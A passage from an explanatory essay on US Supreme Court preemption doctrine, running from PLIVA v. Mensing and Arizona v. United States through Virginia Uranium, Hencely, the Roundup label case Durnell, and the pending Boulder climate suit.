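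Two years later, two women lost a similar claim over a generic drug. Doctors had prescribed Reglan, a digestive medicine, to Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy, but their pharmacists supplied generic versions. Both women took the drug for several years and developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe movement disorder. They sued the generic manufacturers for failing to warn them adequately.

Under a 1984 federal statute, a company can sell a generic drug without repeating the original clinical trials, but its label must match the brand-name label. The FDA interpreted its rules to mean that a generic manufacturer could not strengthen a warning by itself and could only ask the agency to seek a change in the brand-name label, which the generic label would then follow. In *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011), the Court held 5–4 that this made it impossible for manufacturers to comply with both federal law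 and a state-law duty to strengthen their warnings.

Thomas, writing for the majority, asked whether a company "could independently do under federal law what state law requires of it." Wyeth could have, because federal law let it change its label before the FDA decided whether to approve the change. The generic manufacturers could not change their labels without the agency's help. Thomas acknowledged that they might have gotten that help by asking. But he reasoned that if this possibility defeated preemption, so would the possibility of persuading the FDA to rewrite its rules or Congress to amend the statute, and courts would hardly ever find a conflict.

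The new test changed who bears the risk of not knowing what an agency would have done. The avocado growers lost in 1963 because they could leave their fruit on the tree a little longer. Wyeth lost because it could not show that the FDA would have refused a stronger warning. The generic manufacturers had not shown this either, and had not asked the FDA, but they won because their compliance with state law depended on the agency's judgment.

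Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent would have required the manufacturers to prove that the FDA would have refused a label change. She rejected Thomas's comparison with lobbying Congress because a company that requests a new label is using existing law, not trying to change it. She also noted that the FDA had the final say over brand-name labels too. The difference in timing mattered only between a label change and the agency's review, and Levine's claim did not seem to have arisen in that period.

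Thomas conceded that from the women's perspective the difference between the two cases "makes little sense". If they had received Reglan itself, they could have sued its manufacturer under *Wyeth*. Generics accounted for 75% of prescriptions by 2009, and studies that Sotomayor cited found that a third to a half of generic drugs no longer had a brand-name version on the market. Patients taking those drugs had no manufacturer to sue over the label. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co. v. Bartlett* (2013), the Supreme Court extended the rule to design-defect claims that depend on a label's adequacy and rejected the argument that a company could comply by withdrawing its drug.

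### Arizona's immigration law

Arizona enacted S.B. 1070 in 2010, with the stated aim of "attrition through enforcement". The federal government sued, and lower courts blocked four provisions. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for five justices in *Arizona v. United States* (2012), and Justice Elena Kagan did not take part.

| Provision | What it did | Ruling | Justices who disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
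| Section 2(B) | Required police to check the immigration status of some people they stopped or arrested | Not preempted at that stage | None |
| Section 3 | Made it a state crime to violate federal alien-registration rules | Field preemption | Scalia, Thomas |
| Section 5(C) | Made it a crime for unauthorized aliens to seek or do work | Obstacle preemption | Scalia, Thomas, Alito |
| Section 6 | Let police arrest without a warrant anyone they had probable cause to believe had committed a deportable offense | Obstacle preemption | Scalia, Thomas, Alito |

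Section 2(B) applied when police had already stopped someone for another reason and reasonably suspected that the person was in the country unlawfully. Federal law encourages local police to share information about immigration status and requires federal officials to answer their questions. Kennedy saw a danger that police would hold people longer just to check their status, but Arizona's courts had not yet interpreted the provision and might decide that it did not allow this. He left later challenges open.

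Arizona defended section 3 by arguing that it punished only what federal law already prohibited. Relying on *Hines*, Kennedy rejected this defense because Congress had occupied the field of alien registration. If states could prosecute, they could bring charges where federal officials had decided not to. The penalties also differed, since Arizona ruled out probation, which federal law allowed.

Kennedy found section 5(C) preempted because it conflicted with federal law, not because Congress had occupied the field. A 1986 federal statute punished employers who knowingly hired unauthorized workers, and its express preemption clause covered state penalties on employers but did not mention penalties on workers. Kennedy found from the statute's history that Congress had considered making unauthorized work a crime and decided against it. Arizona's criminal penalty was therefore an obstacle to the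 balance Congress had chosen. The reasoning resembles Black's in *Hines*, where states could not add features that Congress had left out of a federal law.

Section 6 let state police arrest people for being deportable in circumstances where trained federal immigration officers could not. Kennedy held that this interfered with a removal system in which federal officials decide whether to detain or deport someone. A deportable person generally commits no crime by remaining in the country, and federal officials may decide not to pursue a case for humanitarian or diplomatic reasons.

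Scalia and Thomas would have upheld all four provisions. Scalia argued that states keep a sovereign power to exclude people who have no right to be there, and that a state does not conflict with federal restrictions by enforcing them more strictly than the President wishes. Thomas found no conflict between the ordinary meaning of the state and federal laws. Alito agreed that section 3 was preempted under *Hines*, but he applied the presumption against preemption to section 5(C) because states have traditionally regulated employment. He also thought section 6 added little to the powers police already had.

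### Whether the Constitution supports the obstacle test

Thomas's position in *Arizona* drew on Caleb Nelson's theory in *Preemption* (2000). Nelson begins with the last word of the Supremacy Clause, "notwithstanding". Eighteenth-century legislatures often included similar wording, known as a *non obstante* provision, in their statutes. Courts at the time assumed that a new statute did not implicitly repeal an old one, and they strained to read the two as compatible. Under a *non obstante* provision, they were to give the new statute its ordinary meaning and disregard any older law that contradicted it.

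Nelson's test, whether a state law contradicts a valid federal rule, is broader than physical impossibility. If federal law gives people a right to do something and a state forbids it, people can obey both laws by not doing it, but the laws still contradict each other. The test is narrower than the obstacle test, because a state law can make a federal goal harder to reach without contradicting any federal rule. The theory also rules out a presumption against preemption, since the clause directs judges not to strain to save state law.

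In *Wyeth*, Thomas voted for Levine but refused to join the majority opinion, because he considered all of the Court's obstacle cases "inherently flawed". He also argued that, under the Constitution, a bill becomes supreme federal law only by passing both houses of Congress and going to the President, and that "congressional and agency musings" have not gone through that process. Yet the Court had relied on failed bills in *Hines* and on agency commentary and a government brief in *Geier*.

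Thomas also argued that statutes are compromises, so a judge cannot assume that Congress wanted to pursue a goal without limit. For example, the federal family leave act provides only twelve weeks because that is what its supporters and opponents could agree on. He objected even to the majority's inference in *Wyeth* that Congress had stayed silent because it approved of lawsuits over drugs. Another court could use the same method to treat silence as a reason to displace state law.

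The theory does not always favor the states. In *Mensing*, Thomas used it to argue that courts should not speculate about what an agency might have done to reconcile federal and state duties. Only three other justices joined that part of his opinion. Sotomayor called it a "direct assault" on the presumption against preemption and noted that no party had proposed it. Brian Wolfman and Dena Feldman's *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) questioned whether the presumption would survive.

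Defenders of the obstacle test reply that Congress cannot foresee every state law that would defeat its scheme. To protect its choice to punish employers and not workers, for example, the Congress of 1986 would have had to anticipate a law like Section 5(C), which Arizona passed 24 years later. A preemption clause broad enough to cover every such law might also displace many harmless ones. The obstacle test lets a court wait until a state law actually causes a problem. And if Congress has long drafted statutes expecting courts to find implied conflicts, as Souter suggested in *Crosby*, abandoning the test would change the effect of statutes already passed.

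The reply does not justify every obstacle decision. Breyer's windshield example shows that courts need some rule for conflicts, but Nelson's test would handle that example, because a state that punishes what federal law requires contradicts federal law. In *Geier*, Congress had foreseen lawsuits against car manufacturers and written a savings clause about them. Congress can also legislate against an effect without listing the state laws that might cause it. One statute that the *Wyeth* majority cited lets a federal agency preempt state requirements that "may prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" a company from providing telecommunications services.

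John Ohlendorf's *Textualism and Obstacle Preemption* (2013) defends most of the obstacle cases by Thomas's own standard, the meaning of the text. It relies on scalar implicature, the inference people draw when a speaker chooses the weaker of two statements. Someone who says that some of the guests have left usually implies that others have not. By the same reasoning, a statute that bans new investment in Burma implies that Congress chose not to ban existing investment. But that inference concerns what Congress itself chose to prohibit. To displace a state law, a court must also infer that Congress wanted the states to prohibit no more than it did, and Nelson would require evidence of that instruction in the statute.

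## Since 2016: how far statutory text decides

In 2014 three public utilities in Puerto Rico together owed more than $20 billion and had no legal way to restructure the debt. American cities and their utilities can reduce their debts under chapter 9 of the federal Bankruptcy Code if their state allows it, but a 1984 amendment excluded Puerto Rico's. Puerto Rico passed its own restructuring law, and investment funds that held the utilities' bonds sued. They relied on a clause in chapter 9 that bars state restructuring laws from binding creditors who do not consent.

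The Supreme Court sided with the funds, 5–2, in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016). The Bankruptcy Code treats Puerto Rico as a state except for the purpose of "defining who may be a debtor under chapter 9". Thomas reasoned that this exception only shut the utilities out of chapter 9, so the clause against state restructuring laws still applied to the island. Sotomayor, in dissent, thought Congress had meant the clause only for governments that could use chapter 9. Thomas's reading left Puerto Rico with neither the federal procedure nor its own until Congress passed a special law for it later that month.

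Thomas also wrote in *Franklin* that when a statute has an express preemption clause, the Court does not "invoke any presumption against pre-emption" and looks instead to the clause's plain wording. Eleven years earlier, the Court had applied the presumption to the same express pesticide clause that it later enforced in *Durnell*. The argument for dropping the presumption is that Congress, by writing a clause, has already shown that it meant to displace state law. But the parties nearly always disagree about how much state law Congress meant to displace, and the existence of a clause doesn't settle that. *Franklin* concerned bankruptcy, a subject the Constitution assigns to Congress. In 2018 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia kept the presumption for product-liability suits because *Franklin* had not involved an area that states traditionally regulate. Other appeals courts have dropped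 the presumption for express clauses generally.

### Uranium and identity theft

If a federal statute has no express preemption clause, a party claiming preemption has to find the conflict in some other source, and since 2019 the Court has been stricter about which sources count.

The largest known uranium deposit in the United States lies at Coles Hill, Virginia, and Virginia bans uranium mining. Federal law leaves mining on private land to the states. A federal commission controls the later steps of milling the ore and storing the radioactive waste, and states may not regulate those steps for nuclear safety reasons. The deposit's owner argued that Virginia's real reason for the ban was fear of the later steps. A 1983 case gave this argument some support, because the Court had upheld California's halt on new nuclear plants after accepting that the state's concern was economic.

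Six justices upheld Virginia's ban on uranium mining in *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), but they split evenly over the reasons. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, refused to examine the state legislators' motives because doing so could make a law valid in one state and an identical law invalid in a neighboring one. He also criticized the search for unwritten federal purposes, writing that "some brooding federal interest" should never be enough to displace a state law. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Sotomayor and Kagan, agreed that mining lay outside the federal field but thought Gorsuch's discussion of motives went well beyond what the case required. Chief Justice John Roberts dissented, joined by Breyer and Alito. In his view, the federal statute bars states from regulating nuclear safety, and a state cannot avoid that bar by regulating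 an earlier step for safety reasons.

The stricter view of implied preemption had only three votes in 2019 but gained more in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020). Three immigrants without permission to work had used other people's Social Security numbers to get restaurant jobs, and Kansas convicted them of identity theft and similar crimes. Federal law requires new employees to complete a form showing that they may work, and restricts the use of the form and of "any information contained in" it. Kansas relied instead on the tax-withholding forms, which had the same numbers. The state's supreme court overturned the convictions because the numbers also appeared on the work-eligibility form.

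Alito, writing for five justices, thought this reading absurd because it would stop a state from using even a person's name once it appeared on the form. All nine justices rejected express preemption, but they split 5–4 on implied preemption. Breyer's dissent argued that Congress had left it to federal officials to police fraud committed to prove work authorization. Alito answered that tax withholding is not part of the employment verification system, and that Kansas's laws did not conflict with federal law merely because they overlapped with it. He also repeated Gorsuch's phrase about a brooding federal interest, this time in a majority opinion.

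The defendants also warned that state prosecutions could upset federal enforcement priorities. Alito replied that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, "not the criminal law enforcement priorities or preferences of federal officers." That reasoning is in tension with *Arizona*, where Kennedy had objected that state prosecutors could bring charges that federal officials had chosen not to bring. *Garcia* did not overrule *Arizona*, and the cases differ in that the state of Arizona had legislated about alien registration itself, while Kansas applied general fraud laws. Thomas, joined by Gorsuch, would have gone further and abandoned the obstacle test.

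### The bombing at Bagram

On Veterans Day 2016, Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative who worked in a vehicle yard at Bagram Airfield, wore an explosive vest as he walked toward a five-kilometer race on the base. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist, tried to question him, and Nayeb set off the vest. The explosion killed five people and wounded 17. Hencely survived with a fractured skull and brain injuries, and is permanently disabled.

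Nayeb was hired under an Army policy called "Afghan First", which required contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible. The military knew of his past with the Taliban and approved him anyway. The contractor, Fluor, had to keep him in constant view whenever he was away from his work site. According to the Army's investigation, Fluor let him check out tools he did not need, which he used to build the bomb, and relied on a sign-out system instead of escorting him off the base. He went undetected for nearly an hour on the day of the attack.

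The federal appeals court threw out Hencely's suit under a doctrine it called "battlefield preemption". The doctrine bars tort claims arising from a contractor's wartime combat activities if the contractor was integrated into them under military command. The court based it on the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the United States for some injuries but not for those arising from combat. The combat exception does not mention contractors, but the court inferred from it a federal policy of keeping tort law off the battlefield altogether. On that reading, any state tort duty conflicted with the policy, even a duty to do what the Army had ordered.

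In *Hencely*, the Supreme Court tested this rule against *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the precedent on which the appeals court had based it. In *Boyle*, a Marine pilot drowned after his helicopter crashed, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward. The government's contract required that design, but state law, as the father described it, required the opposite. *Boyle* held that state law gives way in an area of uniquely federal interest only where it is in "significant conflict" with that interest. For equipment the government buys, such a conflict exists when the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier disclosed dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

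*Boyle* also described a case with no conflict. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies its cooling capacity but not how to build it, the manufacturer can add a safety feature that state law requires and still fulfill the contract.

Fluor's position was weaker than the air-conditioner maker's because the government had demanded supervision rather than leaving it unaddressed. The appeals court had assumed that Fluor acted without authority and even against instructions, so Thomas's majority assumed the same. On that assumption, Fluor could have satisfied both the Army and South Carolina by watching Nayeb. The outcome might differ if a suit challenged a decision the military itself had made.

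Alito, joined by Roberts and Kavanaugh, dissented on a constitutional ground that did not depend on *Boyle* or the tort statute. The Constitution gives the power to make war to Congress and the President and expressly withholds it from the states. In his view, this allocation itself preempts any state law that substantially interferes with how the federal government fights. He traced the idea to *McCulloch*, where no statute had exempted the Second Bank from state tax. He also wrote that the presumption against preemption did not apply, because it rests on respect for the states' traditional fields and war has never been one.

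Thomas responded by citing two earlier cases. In 1804 the Court made a Navy captain pay damages for seizing a Danish ship during an undeclared war with France, though he had followed orders. During the Second World War it let Pennsylvania enforce its milk prices against a dealer supplying an Army base. Alito thought neither case was closely comparable, because the first did not apply state law and the second concerned the price of milk in Pennsylvania.

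Most of the precedents Alito relies on protect the government's institutions and officers, or a contractor who did what the government asked. Fluor is none of these. His practical objection is harder to dismiss. Fluor has said it will blame the military for letting Nayeb onto the base, so a trial could involve cross-examining commanders about the "Afghan First" policy and demanding secret documents. The majority relied on the appeals court's finding that Hencely's claims did not require anyone to judge whether military decisions were reasonable, but Alito was mainly concerned with Fluor's defense.

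### The Roundup label

*Durnell*, decided two months later, involved an express preemption clause, unlike *Hencely*. The clause bars state labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. To apply it, a court has to identify the state and federal requirements and then compare them, and an older case guides each stage.

A company can pay a jury's award, such as the $1.25 million the Missouri jury gave John Durnell, without changing its label, so it is not obvious that a verdict is a requirement. *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992) addressed this in a suit against cigarette makers over a smoker's death from lung cancer. A federal statute barred any state "requirement or prohibition" on cigarette advertising that was based on smoking and health. Six justices, in two opinions, read those words to include tort duties, because a jury can award damages only if the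 defendant broke a legal duty.

*Bates v. Dow Agrosciences LLC* (2005) applied that reading to pesticide labels. Farmers complained that a Dow weedkiller stunted crops in a certain kind of soil and that the label didn't warn of this. The Court agreed that their failure-to-warn claim would impose a labeling requirement, but held that the clause does not preempt a state duty equivalent to a federal one, even if the state adds a damages remedy. The federal statute prohibits "misbranded" pesticides, which include those whose labels lack a warning necessary to protect health. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to compare Dow's duty under state law with that prohibition. If federal regulations call for the word "CAUTION", for example, a state jury may not punish a manufacturer for not printing "DANGER".

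In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the Court held that the FDA's premarket approval of a single medical device imposes federal requirements on that device. The FDA reviews certain devices and their labels before sale, and the manufacturer may not change them afterward without permission. The preemption clause for devices is nearly identical to the one for pesticides.

Kavanaugh, who wrote for the majority in *Durnell*, treated *Riegel* as decisive. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Gorsuch, thought *Bates* controlled. They read the words of the clause as follows:

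| Part of the comparison | Kavanaugh's majority | Jackson's dissent |
|---|---|---|
| State requirement | Put a cancer warning on Roundup | Give adequate warnings of danger |
| Federal requirement | Use the label the EPA approved, which has no cancer warning | Do not sell a misbranded pesticide; follow any regulations that define misbranding |
| Result | The state duty adds to the federal one | The duties match, so the claim survives |

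Both sides could have accepted Jackson's statement of Missouri's general rule, but they disagreed about how specifically to describe the duties. Kavanaugh thought her description far too general, because almost any failure-to-warn claim matches a federal rule that labels must carry the necessary warnings. If that match were enough, juries in different states could demand different labels for the same product, and the clause, which Congress titled "Uniformity", would accomplish little.

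Jackson answered with another provision, under which registering a pesticide with the EPA is not "a defense for the commission of any offense" under the statute. Registration is only initial evidence that the label complies. She argued that if an approved label can still break federal law, approval cannot determine what the label must contain. Kavanaugh read the provision as covering federal enforcement, not state suits. He also doubted that the EPA would ever penalize a manufacturer for using an approved label, and the government's lawyer had told the Court that the agency does not do so. Jackson cited a counterexample involving Roundup. In 1999 the EPA approved a label that did not warn that the product could leak onto the user, and the following year it fined Monsanto for misbranding. The majority did not respond to this example.

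The two opinions also disagree about *Bates*. Jackson asked why, if the approved label settled everything, the Court sent the farmers' case back for more comparison. Kavanaugh answered that the EPA reviews safety closely but had not reviewed whether the Dow product worked, so its approval decided nothing about effectiveness. The distinction is reasonable, but *Bates* did not rest its main holding on it, and soon afterward the Court also sent a safety case against Monsanto back for reconsideration.

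Kavanaugh has the stronger argument on one further point. Jackson pointed out that at least six times the EPA had let manufacturers add state-specific cancer warnings without prior approval. That would matter a great deal to impossibility preemption, since under *Mensing* a company must do what state law requires if it can do so by itself. But the majority never reached impossibility. The test under the express clause is what federal law requires, so a warning that federal law merely permits is still an addition when a state demands it. An express clause can therefore preempt a state duty that a manufacturer could easily have obeyed.

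Before *Durnell*, nearly every court to consider the question had allowed such suits. The Supreme Court noted that similar clauses govern labels in several other industries, so its reading will matter beyond pesticides. The majority did not mention the presumption against preemption. Jackson rested her dissent on the text and mentioned the presumption only to say that *Bates* had used it as a second ground. *Franklin* seems to have changed how both sides argue about express preemption clauses, even where the state law protects health.

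### Whether an agency can make supreme law

Thomas joined Kavanaugh's opinion in full but wrote separately about a step the parties had taken for granted. An EPA decision is not part of the Constitution or a treaty, and it has not gone through Congress as a federal law must.

He borrowed a dilemma from the legal scholar David Rubenstein. If an agency's action is "Law", the agency seems to be exercising power that the Constitution gives to Congress. If it is not, the Supremacy Clause does not make it supreme over state law.

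Thomas then qualified this point, writing that as long as courts give agency action the force of law, states should probably not compel people to act against it. He had also accepted in *Wyeth* that valid federal regulations can preempt state law. He objects mainly to how much power agencies have. If they did not make what he considers core legislative choices, such conflicts would be much rarer.

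*Durnell* is not the best case for his objection, because Congress wrote the clause that displaces state law. The clause gives effect to whatever is required "under" the statute, and a second provision authorizes the EPA to issue regulations, so Congress arguably did the preempting and the agency supplied the content. The objection applies more strongly to *Geier*, where the conflict lay in a department's own balancing of airbags and seatbelts.

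### A clause with an exception

Congress can also limit an express preemption clause by writing an exception into it. The statute in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026) bars state laws "related to a price, route, or service" of trucking companies and of brokers, who match shippers with trucks. An exception preserves a state's "safety regulatory authority" with respect to motor vehicles.

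Shawn Montgomery was badly hurt when a truck hit his stopped vehicle. He sued the trucking company and the broker that had hired it, alleging that the broker should have known the company was unsafe. Hiring truckers is a broker's service, so the main clause seems to cover the claim. The dispute was over the exception. Montgomery argued that tort suits are one way a state regulates safety and that careful hiring keeps dangerous trucks off the road. The opposing argument is that a broker operates no vehicles, and that a rule about whom it hires is too remote from vehicles.

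In *Durnell*, Jackson cited *Montgomery* as an example of Congress deciding how far a statute displaces state law. The pesticide statute has no comparable exception for safety warnings on labels, so a state worried about cancer may ban Roundup but may not take the less drastic step of requiring a warning.

### Boulder's climate suit

The Court opened its next term on 5 October 2026 with a dispute that no express preemption clause settles. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in state court in 2018 over the local costs of climate change, including worse wildfires. They say the companies played down the risks for years despite what their own research showed. The Climate Litigation Database's *Suncor Energy (U.S.A.) Inc. v. County Commissioners of Boulder County* lists claims of nuisance, trespass, unjust enrichment, conspiracy and violation of Colorado's consumer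 protection act. Dozens of similar suits are pending in other states.

The companies offer two theories, both supported by the Trump administration. The broader theory is that the Constitution's structure prevents one state from regulating or imposing liability for conduct beyond its borders, at least for greenhouse gases, which cross every border. The narrower theory is that the Clean Air Act gives the federal government control of emissions, and that awarding damages for emissions would in effect regulate them.

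The second theory has a useful precedent in *International Paper Co. v. Ouellette* (1987), a Clean Water Act case. The Court held that Vermont residents could sue a New York paper mill for polluting their lake under New York law, but not under Vermont law. Otherwise a mill would have to satisfy the law of every downstream state. Applying the source state's law is awkward for climate change, because the emissions come from everywhere.

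Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, replied that the case concerns producers' deception, not emissions. As in *Durnell*, much depends on how one describes the state duty. Colorado is doing what states have always done if the duty is to tell the truth about a product, but the suit looks more like pollution control if the companies must pay because people burned the fuel. Even Justice Kagan, who compared the case with the tobacco and opioid suits, suggested at one point that Boulder's theory of injury depends on excessive emissions.

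Kavanaugh repeatedly cited earlier decisions that, in his words, "make crystal clear" that interstate air and water pollution are federal issues. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *Environmental Protection* describes a brief that offers an answer. In the early pollution cases, states sued directly in the Supreme Court, which applied federal law because neither state's law could fairly govern the other. Boulder is not a state and sued in a Colorado court. That distinguishes the early cases, but not *Ouellette*, whose plaintiffs were private landowners.

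Reporters had different impressions of the argument. Roll Call's *State climate suits face skeptical Supreme Court* (2026) described a majority that doubted Boulder's case, and Roberts worried that a win for Boulder would lead to similar suits from every state. Drugmand (2026), in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*, stressed the justices' resistance to the companies' constitutional theory. Kagan asked what text and precedent supported it, and Roberts pointed out that a person may sue at home over a rock thrown across a state border. Patteson reported in *Amy Coney Barrett calls oil companies' arguments 'slippery' in climate suit* (2026) that Justice Barrett also had doubts about the companies' arguments.

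These accounts are compatible, since a justice can reject the constitutional theory and accept the one based on the Clean Air Act. *Hencely* also made the constitutional theory harder to win on, because six justices had refused in April to find preemption in the Constitution's structure even in a case about war.

The statutory theory also has a difficulty, since it could block state law where there is no federal regulation. In 2026 the EPA renounced its authority to regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act, a decision now being challenged in other courts. When the government's lawyer, Sarah Harris, argued that states may not use their own law to fill a gap in a federal area, Gorsuch pointed to the EPA's decision and wondered whether this meant "nobody can sue at all." Harris answered that Congress had already addressed the issue through its renewable fuel standards. Frankfurter had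 objected to a similar result in 1947, when the Court ended state control of grain warehouse rates that no federal official could set.

The U.S. Supreme Court may not reach any of this. In its order taking *Suncor Energy, Inc. v. Commissioners of Boulder County* (2026), the Court added a question about its own power to hear the case. Federal law generally lets the justices review a state-court case only after a final judgment, and Boulder's has not gone to trial. Justices Thomas, Sotomayor and Jackson raised this problem. The companies' lawyer, Kannon Shanmugam, conceded that the only present harm to his clients was the cost of defending the suit, but argued that dozens of cases seeking billions of dollars made the preemption question urgent.

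Alito has recused himself, so the remaining eight justices could tie. A tie would set no national precedent and would leave in place the Colorado Supreme Court's May 2025 ruling, which let the suit proceed. A dismissal for lack of jurisdiction would also send Boulder back to the Colorado courts. As far as published reports show, the Court has not yet ruled. Roll Call expected a decision by the end of June 2027.
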